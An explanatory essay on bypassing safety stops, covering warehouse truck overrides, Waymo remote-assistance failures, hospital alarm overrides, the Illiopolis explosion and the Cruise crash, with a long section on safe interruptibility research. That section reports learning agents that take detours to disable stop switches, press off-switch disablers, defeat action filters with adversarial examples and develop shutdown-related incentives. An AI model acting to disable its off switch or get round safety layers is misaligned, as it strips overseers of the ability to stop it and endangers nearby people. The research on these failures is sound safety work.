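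Several hazards remain even at 0.3 m/s:

- The engineer may not see a person on the far side of the load.
- The truck can run over a foot, or pin someone against a rack. The energy of motion is small, but the motors keep pushing until the engineer lets go.
- A startled person may grip the control harder instead of releasing it. Some hold-to-run controls have a third position for this reason, so that squeezing hard also stops the machine.
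- A beam at head height can still hit the load, and a badly stacked load can still fall.

A second person on the far side would help with the blind spot, and a limit on motor force would reduce the risk of crushing. Neither measure replaces the scanner, which monitored the floor ahead without the lapses that tiredness and distraction cause in people.

The full bypass has most of these hazards, usually in a worse form, and the network's mistakes could injure someone with the truck at full speed. It is hard to justify when the truck only needs to reach the repair bay. If the warehouse wants to keep the truck in service with a broken scanner, it is better to refuse the override and repair the truck first. The next section covers how reliably people watch and react during an override.

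### Authorising urgent overrides in advance

Even in an emergency, software can carry out most of the eight steps within seconds if people have already agreed who may request an override, for what purpose and within what limits.

Control Engineering's *When should you bypass your safety system?* gives the example of a unit that dries gas by passing it through absorbent granules. The drying produces heat, so low temperatures can mean that the granules have stopped working. The safety system therefore shuts the unit down if at least four of the unit's six temperature sensors read below 110 °F. The unit is also cold at start-up, so this protection would prevent it from starting.

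In the traditional start-up, operators bypass all six sensors, set the valves by hand and slowly increase the flow. They then remove the bypasses one at a time as the readings stabilise, and have to shut the unit down if this takes longer than about ten minutes. Meanwhile, they have to deal with alarms.

Alternatively, engineers program the override in advance. The operator presses one button and increases the flow. The safety system ignores the low temperatures for at most ten minutes, then shuts the unit down if it is still too cold.

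Engineers can also specify which dangers the system must still guard against during such an override. A furnace has to open its fuel valves before the main burner is alight, so the system must briefly ignore the missing main flame. It should still refuse to open the valves if the pilot flame is out, because unburnt gas could build up and explode. The article's author works for Siemens, which sells software of this kind, and gives no accident figures for either method. However, AIChE also recommends automating start-up overrides, with conditions that must be met first and a timer that restores the protection.

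Chevron instead exempts some short jobs from its bypass standard. Staff may bypass a sensor for maintenance or testing for up to 30 minutes if the field and control room stay in constant contact, no other bypass is active in the area, and the device has a documented, risk-based test procedure.

Designers can also decide in advance which protections to bypass in an emergency. The NRC distinguishes two kinds of trip on emergency equipment such as diesel generators. Essential trips protect the equipment from real threats, while most non-essential trips only keep it within a narrow, optimum range. Running outside that range is acceptable in an emergency, so a design can bypass the non-essential trips without anyone assessing the risk at the time.

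The warehouse could do something similar for a truck that blocks an escape route during a fire. It could authorise every trained worker to move a stopped truck up to five metres at 0.3 m/s without a supervisor's approval, if the brakes and red button work. Moving it the full five metres would take about 17 seconds. The worker would still have to look for people in the way, because nobody can know in advance that an aisle will be empty.

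Some emergencies will fall outside anything the designers authorised, and following the full procedure will then cause a delay. For the truck, this usually means a late delivery. If a machine becomes more dangerous the longer it stands still, its designers have to work out the likely emergencies before it goes into service and give it a second way to reach a safe state in case they have missed one.

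## How well do people use the power to override?

Moving the truck slowly to the repair bay depends on an engineer checking the aisle properly and continuing to watch while the truck moves. Robotaxi companies ask people who may be hundreds of miles from the vehicle to make a similar judgement.

### A school bus in Austin

**Remote assistance** is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the robotaxi company's assistants answer specific questions that a car sends, and the car's software can use or reject the answer. The assistants do not drive the cars or watch them continuously.

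On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for an oncoming school bus that was loading children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so Texas law required drivers to wait. Three other cars passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth car went by. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. There was no crash. The National Transportation Safety Board reports these preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) and has not yet determined the probable cause.

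The assistant told the car in one word whether the stop condition held, and the car set off after the reply. The reply therefore had the effect of an override, although formally the assistant had only supplied a fact. The Board has not said how much weight the software gave to the answer.

The software's ability to reject advice should have been the second check. Seven companies told a US senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says the Austin case casts doubt on this. There is also a general reason to doubt it, because a car requests advice when its reading of the scene is uncertain, which is when it has the weakest grounds for rejecting the answer. A useful second check would need something besides that reading and the assistant's opinion of it, such as a second assistant's answer or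 a rule that the car waits until the bus has folded its stop arms or driven away. The Board mentions no such check in its account.

It is unclear why the assistant was wrong. The senator's office asks whether the assistant lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated images. The first seems unlikely, since the assistants without US licences work overseas. Ordinary transmission delay also seems an unlikely cause, because Waymo gives a median of about 150 milliseconds each way for its US centres, and the stop arms were still out when the car moved. The assistant may have had a blocked or unclear view, or the four drivers who had already gone past may have made the bus look inactive. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reports that the passing cars prompted the question to the assistant, but the Board gives only the order of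 events.

Whatever the cause, the question didn't distinguish a wrong "No", which could have killed a child, from a wrong "Yes", which would have made an empty car wait briefly.

Remote assistance may account for only part of the problem. Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because their software could let them slow or stop for a school bus and then keep going, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The company had finished installing the remedy on 17 November. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the company installed it. The agency has not yet established their causes.

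Waymo says in Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but citations depend on someone recording the violation. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, attributes the Austin reports mainly to the enforcement cameras on the city's buses. He roughly estimates that Waymo's record around school buses is perhaps ten times worse than human drivers', whereas Waymo said after the November update that its record was better. Five human drivers passed the same bus on 12 January, but one morning is too little evidence to settle the comparison.

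### When every car asks at once

Even careful human assistants are little help when they are too busy to answer. On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and the slow responses added to congestion.

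The following month, the company told California's regulator that 829 of its cars had spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm (Waymo, 2026). From about 5 pm, requests far exceeded their usual volume, and some cars stood at dark intersections until an assistant replied. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer during the outage. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or others had to retrieve the rest. Some of these stops involved neither a dark signal nor a request for confirmation, because the cars were stuck in traffic.

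Such a backlog forms when questions arrive faster than assistants can answer them. If 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per question, they can answer 40 a minute. At 35 questions a minute, waits are usually short. At 50 a minute, the queue grows by 10 every minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and the last will wait seven and a half minutes. A real queue would grow more slowly as it lengthened, because a waiting car sends no new questions. These numbers are invented, but Waymo had only about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43. That is enough only if cars rarely need help at the same time, and a power failure makes them all need it at once.

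*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold. The agency warns that its records can't cleanly separate the effect of the cars from that of the outage, and that busy staff probably left many incidents unrecorded.

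SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo also blamed the surge in requests for delays on the hotline, which was another way to get a stopped car moving. Both routes failed for the same reason, as two safety layers can when they share a power supply. The stopped cars also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some had to move before others could, which is hard to arrange if assistants handle each car separately.

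Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a fault in the cars' software. The software and the management were connected, though, because Waymo's engineers chose to have the cars wait for an answer, so its managers had to provide enough people to give one. Waymo says the confirmation rule dated from its early deployment, when it had fewer cars.

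Since then, the company has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check. The value of that check depends on how often assistants had told cars to wait, and all seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their assistants intervene.

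### What a high override rate means

Hospitals have studied overrides for much longer. Their records show the effects of **alarm fatigue**, people's tendency to stop responding to alarms after many false or unimportant ones. The override rate alone isn't enough to tell whether people are overriding carelessly or carefully, though a high rate is often taken as a sign of alarm fatigue.

Suppose a machine stops 1,000 times, and 950 of the stops are false. A perfect operator overrides only the 950 false stops, for an override rate of 95%. An operator who overrides 95% of stops without looking has the same rate, but also overrides about 47 of the 50 real stops.

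In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined 157,483 alerts that prescribing software had shown to clinicians, who overrode 52.6% of them. The researchers judged about half of a sample of these overrides appropriate. Clinicians overrode alerts about patients' allergies and kidney function at almost the same rate, 77% and 78%, but the researchers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones. The allergy alerts therefore needed better targeting, while clinicians needed to take the kidney alerts more seriously.

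Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein, make it even easier to get round a warning. A "smart" pump holds a library of drugs with dose limits. A nurse can confirm a dose beyond a soft limit and continue, but can't exceed a hard limit. On many pumps, the nurse can also skip the library, which removes both kinds of limit. Rothschild and colleagues (2005) tested such pumps on 744 heart-surgery patients in *A controlled trial of smart infusion pumps to improve medication safety in critically ill patients*, switching the warnings on in some periods and off in others. There were 2.41 serious medication errors per 100 patient-pump-days with the warnings and 2.03 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Nurses had bypassed the library 571 times, or in 25% of cases, and the researchers thought this partly explained why the warnings hadn't clearly reduced errors. The 25% figure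 doesn't measure how often nurses overrode a soft limit they had seen, or how many of those overrides were mistakes.

In 2006, the HVBG, then the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers, published a survey of safety specialists and others in metalworking, who estimated that about 37% of protective devices on machines were defeated, either permanently or some of the time. This figure is an estimate by people who know the machines, not a count from inspections. It is also a share of devices, whereas the hospital figures are shares of decisions. The difference matters because someone who dismisses an alert has at least had the chance to read it, but a worker who tapes down a guard switch removes the protection for everyone who uses the machine until the tape is removed.

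Workers usually defeat a guard for a practical reason, such as being unable to set up the machine or clear jams with the guard closed. A high rate of defeated guards is thus evidence of bad machine design as well as risky behaviour. Designers who follow ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on guards, are therefore supposed to look for these reasons and remove them.

People are also unreliable at watching for rare events, which a bypass often requires them to do. Mackworth (1948) had people spend two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour. An engineer would find it much easier to supervise a truck without a scanner during a two-minute crawl to the repair bay than for a whole afternoon.

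### The wrong reactor at Illiopolis

On 23 April 2004, an explosion at the Formosa Plastics factory in Illiopolis, Illinois, killed five workers and seriously injured three. The US Chemical Safety Board published its findings in *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007).

The factory made PVC from vinyl chloride, which is flammable, in 24 pressurized reactors. An operator who had been washing out an empty reactor went down to the lower level to drain it. The reactors stood in similar-looking groups, and the Board concluded that he probably turned the wrong way and reached a reactor that was in the middle of a batch.

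An operator tried to open the valve at the bottom of a reactor, but an interlock held it shut because the reactor was under pressure. He apparently believed he was at another reactor, which was empty and whose valve should have opened. He connected an emergency air hose, which bypassed the interlock, and the valve opened. Vinyl chloride poured into the building and ignited while other workers were trying to control the release.

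The interlock's pressure reading was correct. But the lower level had no display showing which reactors were in use, so the operator could see only that the valve wouldn't open. Suppose an operator goes to the wrong reactor once in 1,000 times, and a valve or interlock sticks once in 100. When a valve won't open, a fault is then ten times as likely as a mix-up, so an operator who assumes a fault will be right about 91% of the time. That is reliable enough for most everyday decisions, but far from reliable enough when a mistake could destroy the building.

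The air hose was meant for emergencies, when operators could use it to open the valve and transfer a batch to another reactor. AIChE's *Bypassing a Safety System Can Have Serious Consequences* (2017) accepts bypasses in very few situations, under approved procedures and with compensating measures. At Illiopolis, however, someone who had made a mistake could use the hose just as easily, and the company relied on a written procedure to prevent misuse. A 1992 hazard analysis had recommended changes to the bypass, but a previous owner did not make them.

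The Board recommended that Formosa set site-wide rules on the steps and approvals needed to bypass an interlock. It also recommended that the company design its processes so that human error was less likely to cause a catastrophic release, and act promptly on the risks that hazard analyses and near misses revealed. Approval rules alone might not have saved the workers, because a supervisor who heard only that the valve on an empty reactor was stuck could have shared the operator's mistake and approved the bypass.

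### Helping people decide better

The most direct way to improve people's use of overrides is to reduce false stops, because people who see one learn to expect that the next is probably false too. But changing a stop condition to avoid false stops can also remove real ones, so designers need to know which overrides were justified. If the clinics in Nanji's study had cut back every type of alert that clinicians overrode three times out of four, they would have lost the kidney warnings along with the needless allergy ones.

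A question to a person should include the evidence needed to answer it. For the school bus, the car could send close-up images of the stop arms and lights, and ask whether the arms are folded and the lights are off. It should also accept "can't tell" as an answer, and stay where it is if it gets that answer. At Illiopolis, a reactor number and a pressure reading beside the valve would have given the operator a reason to doubt his belief. These changes might not have worked, since an assistant can misread a clear picture and an operator can ignore a gauge, but they are inexpensive and address mistakes that people actually made.

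For the few stops where a mistake could kill someone, a second independent check is worth the delay. If two assistants each answer wrongly once in 100 times, and their errors are independent, both are wrong once in 10,000. If a tenth of each assistant's errors come from a bad picture that misleads them both, both are wrong about once in 900. The second check should therefore use different evidence where possible, such as school bus positions, which Koopman notes are available in online tracking software.

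Double-checking every question would have made things worse in San Francisco, because it would have doubled the assistants' work. A company could reserve double-checking for school buses and similar cases, and give the car something safe to do if no one answers. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says that Aurora's driverless trucks would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. This is harder for a car already standing at a blocked intersection, so before entering, the car needs to determine whether it can wait there safely.

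Finally, someone has to review repeated requests. Aurora records each remote session under the assistant's user identification, so reviewers can find assistants who often answer wrongly and questions that people often misunderstand. Many requests from one vehicle may indicate a faulty sensor, while a sudden increase across the fleet points to a shared cause, as in the power failure. Reviewers also need to know what happened after each answer, and they should get this information from outside the system that asked the question, as they did in Austin from the cameras on the school buses.

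## Does being stopped teach a controller to avoid stops?

People who see many false stops learn to bypass them. A controller can learn this too if it is trained by reinforcement learning and stops reduce its reward. A network whose weights are fixed after training learns nothing from stops in the warehouse, so the problem arises during training or in a system that keeps learning in operation.

Suppose a truck earns 50 points for reaching a goal. On the direct route, there is a 50% chance that someone stops it, and then it earns nothing. A detour loses 5 points but takes the truck over a switch that disables the stop. On average, the direct route earns 0.5 × 50 = 25 points and the detour earns 50 − 5 = 45. A learner that tries both routes often enough will settle on the detour. It needs only the two averages to do this, not a concept of a stop or a wish to keep running. With these rewards,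 the detour has the higher average whenever the chance of a stop is above 10%.

Stops can distort learning even when there is no switch to disable. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, the more important job. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. These interruptions reduce the average reward for working outside to at most 0.5 per step, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort boxes.

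### A definition of safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong begin by treating an interruption as a temporary change of **policy** (the rule by which a controller chooses an action in each state) rather than as an event in the robot's surroundings. During an interruption, the controller follows an interruption policy, such as braking and standing still. Afterwards it returns to its own policy, which they call the base policy.

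The base policy is **safely interruptible** if, however people interrupted it during training, it ends up choosing as well as possible for a world in which nobody will interrupt it again. Let V\* be the future reward of the best uninterrupted policy from the situation at time t, and V the future reward of the learned base policy from the same situation, also without interruptions. The definition requires that

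V\* − V → 0 as t grows.

A weaker version requires only that the average gap shrink to zero. Both versions must hold for every rule about when to interrupt and every interruption policy, but designers may choose how reliably stops take effect while the controller is learning. In the opening example, the direct route earns 50 if nobody interrupts and the detour earns 45, so a safely interruptible truck learns to take the direct route.

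The definition assumes that the designers chose the right reward. If they forgot to penalise collisions with people, the best uninterrupted policy might be to drive at people. A safely interruptible truck would then keep driving at people and depend on the stop each time, because it has learned to disregard the interruptions that could have taught it to avoid them.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

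Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement-learning methods. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate part of the way towards a target. If r is the reward just received, s′ the next state and γ a discount that makes later rewards count for less, the targets are

Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′)

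Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the controller actually takes next.

An interruption changes the action the controller actually takes, so it enters Sarsa's target but not Q-learning's.

An example adapted from Orseau and Armstrong's proof shows the effect, with γ = 0.5. A truck can stay in the aisle and earn 0.9 per step, which is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + … = 1.8, or enter a loading bay and earn 1 per step, which is worth 2. But people interrupt half of its steps in the bay, and each interruption makes it stand still for one step and earn nothing. Suppose its table contains the correct values for a world without interruptions. Standing still for a step is then worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.

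When the truck enters the bay, Q-learning's target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, whether or not someone then interrupts. Sarsa's target is also 2 if nobody interrupts, but 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 if someone does. Sarsa's average target is 1.75, less than the 1.8 for staying in the aisle. Later updates reduce this average further, because the lowered estimates are used to compute one another's targets. The Sarsa truck therefore learns to avoid the bay.

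Orseau and Armstrong fix this problem in Sarsa with a small change to the target, which uses an action drawn from the base policy instead of the one the interruption imposed. They prove that the resulting algorithm, Safe Sarsa, is safely interruptible.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) shows that the distinction between off-policy and on-policy methods is a poor guide to which are safe. Q-learning is called off-policy because it can learn the value of one policy while following another, whereas Sarsa is on-policy. Yet one on-policy generalisation of Sarsa learns to behave like Q-learning, while Sarsa itself and evolution strategies, which try random variations of a whole policy, each learn to behave differently. Designers therefore have to examine the particular update rule. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust the policy directly, without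 a table of values, are as easy to repair.

### A stop that sometimes has to fail

The proofs apply only when the number of states is finite, every state can be reached from every other, rewards are bounded, and the size of the updates shrinks at a suitable rate. The controller also has to try every action in every state infinitely often, while its share of random actions falls to zero.

A perfectly reliable stop can violate the condition on exploration, since a truck that always halts at the door of the loading bay never learns the value of working there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore introduce θ, the probability that a requested stop takes effect. θ must approach 1, but slowly. In one of their schedules, θ = 1 − c/√n after n visits to a state, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, one stop in ten would fail after 100 visits and one in a hundred after 10,000. A smaller c makes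 these failures rarer but slows exploration.

A schedule that sometimes ignores stops is unacceptable for a red button that must work at all times. Engineers can use such a schedule in a simulator, where an ignored stop hurts nobody, or they can keep the stop reliable and give up the theorem's guarantee. The choice may be less stark in practice. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use similar schedules, which they say are slow because they allow for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step.

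Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018), in *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point to another assumption, that the controller perceives its surroundings perfectly. They show that if an adversary can interfere, designers must trade the chance of reaching the best policy against the chance of escaping a danger the adversary has created.

### The off-switch gridworld

The theorems are about learners that use tables of values, but most learned controllers are neural networks. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, tested two neural-network learners in a small grid that represents a warehouse. The agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. The direct route passes through a narrow corridor with an interruption cell, which has a 50% chance of holding the agent until the episode ends, while it keeps losing a point per step. A button elsewhere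 in the grid disables the interruption, and using it takes about four extra steps.

A2C, which is on-policy, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an off-policy relative of Q-learning, learned to ignore the interruptions, as the theory predicts. Leike and colleagues trained each learner 20 times for a million steps and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, so the results reflect training that went fairly well.

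Rainbow's result depended on changing the program so that it learned from the action carried out, not the one the agent proposed. When the interruption replaced "left" with "up", Rainbow learned from "up". If it had learned from "left", its data would have shown that "left" fails half the time in that cell. Rainbow would then have treated the stop as a feature of the corridor, and pressing the button as a good way to deal with it.

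The same paper shows a drawback of off-policy learning. In another grid, a flask of whisky gives the agent 5 points but makes 90% of its later actions random, so it takes much longer to reach gold worth 50. Rainbow drank the whisky because its value estimate assumed it could still walk straight to the gold afterwards. A version with Sarsa's update rule learned to avoid the flask. A controller that disregards interruptions may therefore also disregard its own limitations, which would be a serious fault in a truck with worn brakes.

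### When other machines learn from the stop

A controller in a fleet can also learn from other controllers' stops. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when the car behind is very close. Both cars earn reward for arriving quickly, so the rear car learns to drive too close, even though it receives a small penalty for doing so. Adam then avoids braking even though his brake still works, so he might be unable to slow down safely on a snowy road.

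With several learners there may be no single best policy to converge to, so El Mhamdi and colleagues replace the original definition with **dynamic safe interruptibility**. It has two conditions:

1. Interruptions do not prevent the agents from trying every combination of actions in every state infinitely often.
2. Given the current estimates, the state and the actions taken, the next update does not depend on how likely stops are to take effect.

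They prove that agents meet both conditions if they explore enough, observe everyone's actions and use an update rule like Q-learning's, but not if they observe only their own actions. For example, suppose two trucks each earn a point when they choose the same lane, and people keep forcing the second truck into lane 1. The first truck learns that lane 0 seldom earns a point, although nobody has interrupted it.

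They propose telling every learner when any of them has been interrupted and deleting those steps from the training data. This is safe in their model because whether an interruption occurs depends on the state and the actions, not on what happens next. They warn that deletion can otherwise bias learning, as it likely would with a warehouse scanner. If engineers deleted every step in which someone walked out from behind a rack and tripped the scanner, the remaining data would contain no examples of people walking out.

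### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility gives a controller no incentive for or against being stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a robot can have an incentive to allow a stop. In the game, the robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. Switching off is worth 0.

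Suppose the robot believes that its action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the robot defers to someone who always judges correctly, the good action goes ahead and the bad one doesn't, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average.

Now suppose the person errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

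0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e.

Deferring is worth more than 4 only if the error rate e is below one third. At an error rate of 10%, it is worth 6.8, so the robot does better by leaving its off switch alone than by bypassing the person. Bypassing is better at 40%, where deferring is worth only 3.2.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result for a person who never errs. Deferring to that person is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the person's decision carries information about which it is. The robot would gain nothing by waiting for a switch that went off at random.

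The robot's incentive to defer weakens as it becomes more confident. If it puts the chance of a good action at 99%, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it should defer only to someone who errs less than about 2% of the time. A robot that is completely certain should defer only to someone who never errs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also concludes that a robot has less incentive to allow a switch-off when it is too certain what the person wants and knows the person to be irrational. Sometimes a robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But a robot that is confident and wrong has just as little incentive to defer.

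They also consider a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. In one version of their formula, the person blocks the +10 action 27% of the time but allows the −20 action only 12%. Deferring is then worth about 5.4, still better than acting. But it is doubtful that people err less when more is at stake. The operator at Illiopolis opened a valve on a full reactor, and Britain's nuclear regulator expects the most mistakes in the first minutes of an accident. Mistakes depend on whether the person can see the danger, which the game does not model.

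The game also has no penalty for waiting. If the robot lost 3 points to delay each time it asked a question, deferring to someone with a 10% error rate would average 3.8 points, and the robot would do slightly better by not asking. Waymo's cars in San Francisco faced this kind of delay when they sent more questions than the available people could promptly answer.

The result suggests a direction for engineers to pursue more than a method they can apply. A2C and Rainbow both treat the reward as known, so neither represents any uncertainty about it that a person's decision could resolve.

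### Indifference and the shutdown problem

*New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents Orseau and Armstrong's work as a new approach to corrigibility, an agent's readiness to let people correct it. Readiness could mean only that the agent makes no special effort to disable a stop, or it could mean that the agent also tries to preserve the stop. An indifferent controller is ready only in the first sense. Suppose the cable from a wall-mounted stop button has fallen across the aisle. An indifferent truck won't make a detour to cut the cable, but it will drive over it to save a second. The off-switch gridworld could not reveal this behavior because its button lay off the shortest path. If the button had been on that path, an indifferent agent would have stepped on it.

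In 2015, Soares and colleagues tried to modify an agent's goals so that it would accept shutdown and otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Soares's group could at best make the agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) that the difficulty is more general. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves that agents whose preferences meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence the button, even when they have to sacrifice something to do so. More patient agents, which value later rewards more, will sacrifice more.

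He proposes dropping one of those conditions, that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. The agent would have preferences between two runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. This differs from indifference, because a truck that was indifferent between running for one hour and for two would prefer the longer run if it earned one extra point, whereas a truck with no preference between them would still have none. In later work from 2025, he argues that under further conditions such an agent ignores how its choices affect the probability of a long or short run. In the opening example, it would compare the routes as if their chances of an early stop were equal. A full run earns 50 by the direct route and 45 by the detour, so the agent would take the direct route and leave the switch alone.

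Thornley and colleagues trained small gridworld agents towards this behaviour. The reward for collecting coins shrank each time an agent repeated a run length, so the agents learned to vary the length at random while still collecting coins effectively at each length. It is unclear whether the method would work for large networks. It also doesn't stop a controller from driving over the fallen cable, because doing so saves a second in a run of any length.

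Engineers can reply that a stop shouldn't depend on the controller's motives. They can bury the cable and have the monitor brake the truck when the button's signal disappears. This is the more dependable solution for a truck with a few known ways to affect its surroundings. It becomes harder as the controller gains more ways to act, because the designers have to find and block every way it could interfere with the stop.

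### Training behind a safety layer

Many controllers train with a safety layer already in place, so designers have to decide what the controller learns from each intervention, starting with which action to record. If a truck's controller proposes accelerating towards a person and the layer brakes instead, recording "accelerate" with the result teaches the network that accelerating towards a person slows the truck. Recording "brake" teaches it how the truck behaves, and also keeps learners like Rainbow from attributing the stop to the aisle. But then the network never learns what accelerating would have done, and may keep proposing it. The best record contains the state, the proposed action, the executed action, the result and whether the layer intervened. Engineers can then choose the data that suits their update rule, and count how often the network still proposes something dangerous.

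Penalising the network for each intervention as well can strengthen its incentive to disable the stop. In the opening example, a penalty of 10 points per stop reduces the direct route's average from 25 to 20, while the detour past the switch still earns 45. If the detour led around a group of people instead, the same penalty would teach the truck something useful. The reward doesn't distinguish between these detours, because both reduce the number of stops. There is some evidence that learners find ways to defeat a safety layer. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* cites an experiment in which an agent defeated a learned filter on its actions by learning to produce adversarial examples, inputs that cause a network to misclassify them. It is safer to penalise the danger itself, such as passing too close to a person, and to measure it with an instrument that the controller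 can't influence.

The opposite approach, which Armstrong proposed in 2015, is to compensate the controller for the reward it loses. With 50 points of compensation per stop, the direct route earns 50 whether or not someone stops the truck, so the detour is no longer worthwhile. Below 40 points, the truck still earns more by taking the detour, and above 50, it earns more from being stopped than from reaching the goal, so it learns to seek stops. In 2017, Riedl and Harrison suggested continuing the interrupted episode in a simulation, which would supply the missing reward without anyone having to guess it, provided the simulation is accurate.

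Finally, the layer may be absent after training. Carr and colleagues counted how often agents entered a forbidden state during 5,000 training episodes and afterwards, and averaged the counts over six simulated environments. Each episode could contain at most one violation.

| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Kept on throughout | 0 | 0 |
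| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

An agent that trains with a shield learns to avoid some violations. After the shield was suddenly removed, the agent committed about half as many violations as one trained without a shield. But it also comes to rely on the shield to block its mistakes. When the shield was removed gradually, it sometimes let a forbidden action through, and the agent received the negative reward that the shield had previously prevented. The agent committed 27 violations while learning this way, which is acceptable in a simulator but not around people.

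Bypassing the scanner in the warehouse suddenly removes its protective stop. If the truck's network trained only with that stop active, a collision-free record is weak evidence of how it will drive during half an hour without the scanner. Engineers should test the network in simulation with the stop switched off before anyone allows it to drive the truck without the scanner.

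## How should a system treat a learned controller that asks to continue?

A learned controller that asks to continue usually has no evidence beyond what it had when it was stopped. Its training may also have rewarded it for finishing tasks. Operators want to finish their work too, but they can check the situation in person, and their employer can hold them responsible for a bad decision.

A request to continue is evidence that the danger is absent only if the controller asks more often when it is absent than when it is real. Suppose the danger is real in one stop out of five. If a controller with separate evidence asks to continue after 95% of false stops and 5% of real ones, a request lowers the chance of real danger from 20% to 1.3%. If it asks after 95% of both, the chance stays at 20%, however confident the wording. A controller that misreads the scene or favours completing its task is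 more likely to ask after every stop.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her at about 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph before stopping again.

Cruise (2024) filed the investigators' report, which includes a root-cause analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, with California's utilities regulator. After an impact, the car's software selected either an emergency stop or a milder response, pulling over to the outermost lane, depending partly on where the car was hit. It determined this from the last tracked positions of nearby objects. The pedestrian was so close that the relevant laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the tracking system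 placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The software therefore recorded a side impact and selected the pullover. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the software didn't accept the position.

The software that got the pedestrian's location wrong also determined that the stop could end. If a safety layer had relied on that software to judge whether moving was safe, the judgement would have rested on the same error. A side camera provided better evidence, showing the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. A separate signal, a mismatch between wheel speeds, triggered the final stop, and the car still had not recognised that a person was underneath.

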